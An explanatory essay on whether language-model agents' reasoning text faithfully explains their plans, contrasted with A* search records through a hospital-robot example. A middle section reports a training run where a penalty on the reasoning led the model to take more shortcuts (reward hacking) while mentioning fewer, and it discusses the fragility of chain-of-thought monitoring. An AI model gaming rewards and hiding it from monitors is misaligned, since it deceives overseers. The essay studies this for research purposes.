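Sukkerd's method might find the bridge without her help, because it plans again to look for a route with fewer disturbances. If that second search isn't also cut short, it will find that the bridge takes one minute longer than the corridor and disturbs one fewer patient. The usual template would then produce an explanation that avoiding the disturbance isn't worth the extra minute, which is false at a weight of 2. The program should compare the total costs before it fills in the template, and send the robot over the bridge if its total is lower.

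## Do the two kinds of explanation carry over to language-model agents?

The hospital robot can report that it never examined the bridge because its planner keeps a list of places and a formula for comparing routes. A language model can plan the same delivery without either. It writes text in small pieces called tokens, each time choosing a likely continuation of the text so far. Given a description of the hospital, it might write:

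"The lobby is quickest but disturbs three patients. The garden disturbs nobody but takes nine minutes. The corridor is a good compromise, so I'll go that way."

This reads like a process explanation because it seems to show the model considering one route after another, but it is not a log from a search procedure. If the nurse asks why the corridor is better than the lobby, the model might add, "Patients' rest matters more than saving two minutes." That reads like a preference explanation, though nobody gave the model a weight on disturbances that this answer could describe.

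### Where the text comes from

*Position* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2025) describes how developers train "reasoning models", which write a long passage before they answer. During training, the model writes reasoning and an answer to a problem, a separate program checks the answer, and the developers adjust the model to make texts ending in correct answers more likely. The program typically doesn't check the reasoning, so if the answer is correct, muddled reasoning earns as much reward as sound reasoning.

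The reasoning does influence the answer, because the model writes the answer as a continuation of it. But a passage can help the model without describing how it reached its decision. Kambhampati and colleagues suggest, as a speculative idea, that the reasoning works like extra text added to the question. If T is the task and R is the added text, training favours an R for which

P(correct answer, given T and R) > P(correct answer, given T alone).

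R can satisfy this inequality without making sense to a person. Some strings that look like gibberish also change a model's behaviour.

A language model might write "The garden takes too long" but reject the garden for some other reason. A*'s record is different because the program adds the entry "examined the lobby" when it examines the lobby.

A rationale written after the choice is even less connected to it, since it can't have influenced the choice. The nurse can still test whether it fits the model's behaviour. Suppose the model writes that it counts each disturbance as two minutes. The lobby then counts as 10 minutes, so the model should choose it over the corridor once the corridor takes more than eight minutes. If the model still chooses the corridor at 12 minutes, its choice implies that it counts each disturbance as at least four minutes. If the stated weight passes many such tests,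 the nurse can use it to predict the model's choices, even though nobody has found that weight inside the model.

Many language-model agents send requests to other programs, for example to look up a travel time on a map, and these requests leave a dependable record of part of the agent's work. Kambhampati and colleagues distinguish these "tool calls" from the reasoning text because the receiving program has to be able to interpret them. A log of tool calls could show the nurse that the agent looked up the lobby and the corridor but never the garden, though it would not show how the agent used the results.

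### Should a rationalisation count as an explanation?

Langley rejected plausible rationalisations in 2019, before language models were commonly used for planning. He concluded that agents should decide in ways that are transparent and easy to communicate, and that opaque policies learned from large training sets "will not suffice". A language model that makes up a reason when asked also lacks the stored record of alternatives that he wanted agents to consult.

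Being this strict seems justified, because if the model had chosen the lobby, it could have written "The ward needs its supplies quickly" just as fluently. If a model can produce an equally good reason for any route, its reasons don't help the nurse predict which route it will take tomorrow.

One objection is that people's explanations have the same weakness, so it may seem unfair to accept theirs and reject a machine's. Langley accepts that people's accounts of their own decisions are "seldom perfect" but thinks they often offer important insight. Kambhampati and colleagues are more sceptical. They cite the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson and argue that people give such accounts to teach or convince others, and that the accounts may reveal little about how people decided. However, engineers can build an agent that records its decisions, which they can't do with a person.

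Another objection is that a rationalisation can be useful whatever produced it. The nurse can check "The lobby disturbs two more patients" against the map, and if she only has to decide whether to accept the route, she may not care how the model chose it. Kolářová and Schmude's argument about people affected by decisions supports this, since those people often want to know whether a decision is defensible. But an engineer who wants to prevent more bad routes needs to know what caused the model to choose this one.

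Another objection is that Langley's standard excludes partial evidence. Written reasoning that usually reflects the real decision could help people notice problems, even if they can't rely on it in any single case.

These are good reasons to let people read rationales, but not to present the rationales as accounts of how the agent decided. The robot could label such an answer "reasons to accept this route" and keep "why I chose this route" for answers it can support with a record.

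### Checking reasoning against A*

Kambhampati and colleagues cite *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025), which found that models' answers are not always faithful to the reasoning that precedes them. They also list *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) among the studies that found a model's written reasoning to be an unreliable guide to its internal computations.

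Ordinary reasoning text is hard to check. DeepSeek's R1, which displays its full reasoning, can write pages about a small planning problem. Kambhampati's group therefore trained networks to write reasoning that a program could verify. Each training example contained a maze, the record of A*'s search through it, and the path A* found. When a trained network solved a new maze, the researchers could check whether the search record it wrote was a valid A* search that led to its path.

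The researchers found only a loose connection between valid records and correct paths, especially in mazes unlike the ones used for training. They then trained other networks on swapped records, pairing each maze with the record of a search through a different maze. These networks found correct paths at least as often as the first ones. Accuracy dropped only when the training data mixed correct and swapped records. Further training that rewarded correct paths made the networks trained on swapped records more accurate, but the records they produced remained almost entirely invalid.

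The length of the text would also have misled a user who took a long passage for careful planning. A network trained on complicated mazes often failed on an open space with no walls, where A* would need very little searching. It wrote extremely long records for these easy problems, in many cases until it reached its length limit.

These experiments show that a network can find good plans while writing a nonsensical account of its search, but not that every language model does so. Using the content of swapped records wouldn't help a network, whereas using the content of valid records might. The group's work with general-purpose models strengthens the finding, however. The researchers fine-tuned Llama and Qwen models to answer questions in steps that a program could check. The models often reached correct answers after incorrect steps, and training them on incorrect steps with correct answers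 worked better than training on correct steps.

Kambhampati and colleagues argue that any match between the reasoning text and the computation may be accidental, though they don't claim the text is always meaningless. They therefore recommend that users check the plan itself rather than judge it by the reasoning text.

### A penalty that reached the reasoning

Training can also make reasoning text less informative. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts (scoring well without doing the task as intended) accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well.

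Cheng (2026), in a series of forum posts titled *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Words related to shortcuts appeared 61% less often in the model's reasoning, but signs of shortcuts in its solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If the number of shortcuts rose in line with those signs, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start there were 126 at the end:

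| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcuts mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 |
| Shortcuts not mentioned | 11 | 46 |
| Total | 100 | 126 |

The problem had grown, and the number of unmentioned shortcuts had roughly quadrupled, but someone who counted only the words would have thought the problem had shrunk by more than half.

In a comparable run where the penalty did not apply to the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, which suggests that the penalty caused the change. Google analysed only one small run, which was not part of any production model, so the size of the effect could differ elsewhere. Google cites the case as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

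A designer could make a similar mistake with a planning agent by rewarding reasoning that users find reassuring. The agent might then learn to leave out the doubts and rejected routes that a nurse would most need to see.

In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) nevertheless recommend monitoring written reasoning for signs that an agent intends to misbehave, alongside other safeguards. They accept that monitoring will miss some misbehaviour and warn that it may be fragile. Kambhampati and colleagues think it unwise to depend on such monitoring where safety is critical.

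The Google figures support part of each view. At the end of training, the model's reasoning still mentioned nearly two-thirds of its shortcuts, so reading it would have been worthwhile. But the absence of any mention was much weaker evidence of good behaviour than at the start. The method may become less useful, since OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) predicts that more capable models will be harder to monitor through their reasoning. *Astra appears to think without showing its work, and the people* (Constantin, 2026) reports that safety researchers already think OpenAI's Astra does less of its reasoning in visible text.

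### Can people understand the reasoning?

The reasoning that helps a model most may be the hardest for people to read. Kambhampati's group trained smaller models on several kinds of reasoning text and asked people to rate the same texts. R1's long, meandering passages produced the most accurate models, but people rated them lowest for interpretability, faithfulness and predictability.

DeepSeek ran into the same conflict. An early version of R1 mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning, and the company retrained it to write more readably. Kambhampati and colleagues report that the retraining made the model's answers less accurate, with no measured improvement in the validity of its reasoning.

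Most users never see a model's full reasoning, because OpenAI, Google and Anthropic don't display it and may provide only a summary. The group tested how full reasoning and summaries affect people's trust, using problems whose answers participants could not check themselves. Both made people trust right and wrong answers more, and made them more likely to accept a wrong answer than when they saw the answer alone. Like the explanations in the experiment by Silva and colleagues, the text supported the answer whether or not it was correct.

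### Trust in a plan that looks reasonable

People may also trust a plan without any explanation. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), 248 people used a language-model assistant that first wrote a step-by-step plan and then carried it out in a simulation. Three of the six tasks had a sound plan and three had a flawed one. Some participants could edit the plan, some could correct the agent's actions, some could do both and some neither. Everyone answered whether they trusted the plan to produce a correct outcome.

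The table shows the results for the 63 people who could only watch. He and colleagues report how often people's trust matched the plan's quality, so it is easy to calculate how many trusted each plan.

| Task | Plan's quality (out of 5) | People who trusted the plan | Correct outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency | 2 | 89% | 0% |
| Pay a credit card bill | 3 | 79% | 78% |
| Book a TV repair | 3 | 90% | 44% |
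| Set alarms | 5 | 94% | 95% |
| Book flights | 5 | 87% | 98% |
| Plan a trip to Japan | 5 | 81% | 6% |

On average, 86% trusted the flawed plans and 87% trusted the sound ones, so trust barely depended on the quality of the plan. The flaws could be subtle. In the currency task, the plan put two transactions into one step, but the agent could carry out only one action per step, so it missed one.

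The measure of calibrated trust has a weakness, though. It counts trusting the credit card plan as a mistake, although the agent usually paid the bill correctly. It also counts trusting the Japan plan as correct, although the agent nearly always chose an unsuitable itinerary when carrying it out. Nobody could have predicted that failure from the plan's quality alone.

Editing the plans didn't improve people's calibration. The edits improved the currency plan slightly but made all three sound plans worse on average. Letting people correct the agent's actions helped in the Japan task, where the share of correct outcomes rose from 6% to 23% among people who could not edit the plan. Either kind of involvement also made the work more demanding.

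The study shows that people can read a clear plan, and even edit it, without noticing what is wrong. It compared levels of user involvement, not explanations, so it doesn't show whether a process or preference explanation would have helped. The assistant ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, which is far weaker than current models. A newer agent would probably make fewer mistakes, but people might not be better at spotting them.

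### Showing plans or asking about preferences

Sometimes an agent plans correctly for a request that doesn't reflect what the user would accept. Suppose the nurse asks for a route of at most five minutes. Only the lobby route qualifies, so the robot can truthfully explain that it chose the only route within her limit. She might have accepted the six-minute corridor route to spare two patients, but she didn't know about that option.

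Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *How Should Planning Agents ReSHAPE Their Search Space?*, studied how language-model agents can revise such requests before a planner starts searching. A revised request can include a trade-off of the form

A, or (a looser version of A, and B).

In their example, a traveller asks for restaurants rated at least 3.8 but would also accept a rating of 3.3 if meals cost less than $30 on average. The nurse's version would be "at most five minutes, or at most six if the route disturbs no more than one patient".

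The researchers built 88 travel tasks and 87 shopping tasks, each with a simulated user whose preferences were hidden from the agent. The agent could ask questions or show plans until the user had responded ten times. Because the researchers knew the preferences, they could calculate exactly which plans the user would accept.

In the travel tasks, adding the right trade-off to the request raised the rate at which one planner found an acceptable plan from 12% to 55%. When agents revised the requests themselves, their versions allowed at most 32% of the acceptable plans, weighted by how strongly the user felt about each plan. The request with the correct trade-off allowed over 52%. Zhang and colleagues attribute the gap to agents asking about preferences that people don't know they have until they see the options.

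They then compared asking with showing, using the same model and the same number of responses. They scored each revised request from 0 to 100, and a request scored high only if it allowed most of the acceptable plans and few others. In the travel tasks, showing plans outside the current request raised the score by 9.7 points with Gemini 3.6 Flash (95% confidence interval 5 to 15) and by 11.2 points with Claude Sonnet 4.6.

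The design may have favoured showing plans, because the simulated users answered without giving numbers or thresholds. Without numbers, an answer to "How much lower a rating would you accept?" is of little use, but "I'd take this one" is still informative. As a check on the simulated users, 20 people chose between a plan that fitted a request and one that didn't. Most of them agreed with the simulated user in 11 of 12 scenarios, and they split evenly in the other.

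Zhang and colleagues tested ways to learn people's preferences rather than ways to explain a plan, but their results matter for preference explanations, which work best if users can compare the agent's priorities with their own. A nurse may not know whether avoiding a disturbance is worth two extra minutes until she sees the lobby and corridor routes side by side. The alternatives in a preference explanation could help her work out what she wants, as well as why the robot chose its route.

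### Letting a language model describe a planner's record

A conventional planner can provide the search record that a language model lacks, and the language model can then explain that record in readable language. The systems that use language models to answer questions about a search tree work this way, though they still make mistakes. For the hospital robot, A* would plan the route and save its search record, and a language model would use the record to answer the nurse.

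The language model could still claim, falsely, that the planner compared all three routes. Unlike a model's account of its own planning, however, this claim is one that a program can check. A designer could proceed as follows:

1. The planner saves a complete record of its search.
2. The language model drafts an answer and links each factual statement to an entry in the record.
3. A program compares the statements with the entries and returns any mismatches for correction.
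4. If the answer still contains errors after a few attempts, the robot uses a fixed template instead.

The third step borrows from LLM-Modulo, a planning method from Kambhampati's group. In this method, a language model proposes plans, and separate programs check them and can send back criticism to improve the next proposal.

Checking each statement doesn't detect omissions, such as the unexamined bridge. The program therefore also has to check that the answer includes the reason the planner stopped and any unexamined route that could have been better.

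LLM-Modulo reverses the roles, so it supports different explanations. Suppose a language model proposes the lobby and the garden, and a program calculates their costs as 10 and 9, so the robot crosses the garden. "The garden costs 9 and the lobby costs 10" is a faithful preference explanation, because the program used those numbers to choose. A process explanation can list the two proposals and their costs, but it can't explain why the model never proposed the corridor. An explanation of an A* search can justify skipping a route by showing that the route couldn't have been better, but a list of a language model's proposals doesn't rule out a better route that the model never proposed.

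Language models also translate people's requests into conditions that a conventional planner can use, as in the tasks that Zhang and colleagues studied. The planner's explanations are then faithful to the translation, which may be wrong. If the nurse asks for "a quiet route" and the language model turns this into a ban on disturbing anyone, A* will choose the garden. It can correctly explain that every other route disturbs at least one patient. The nurse has to see the ban to find the mistake, so the robot should show her the translated request before it sets off.
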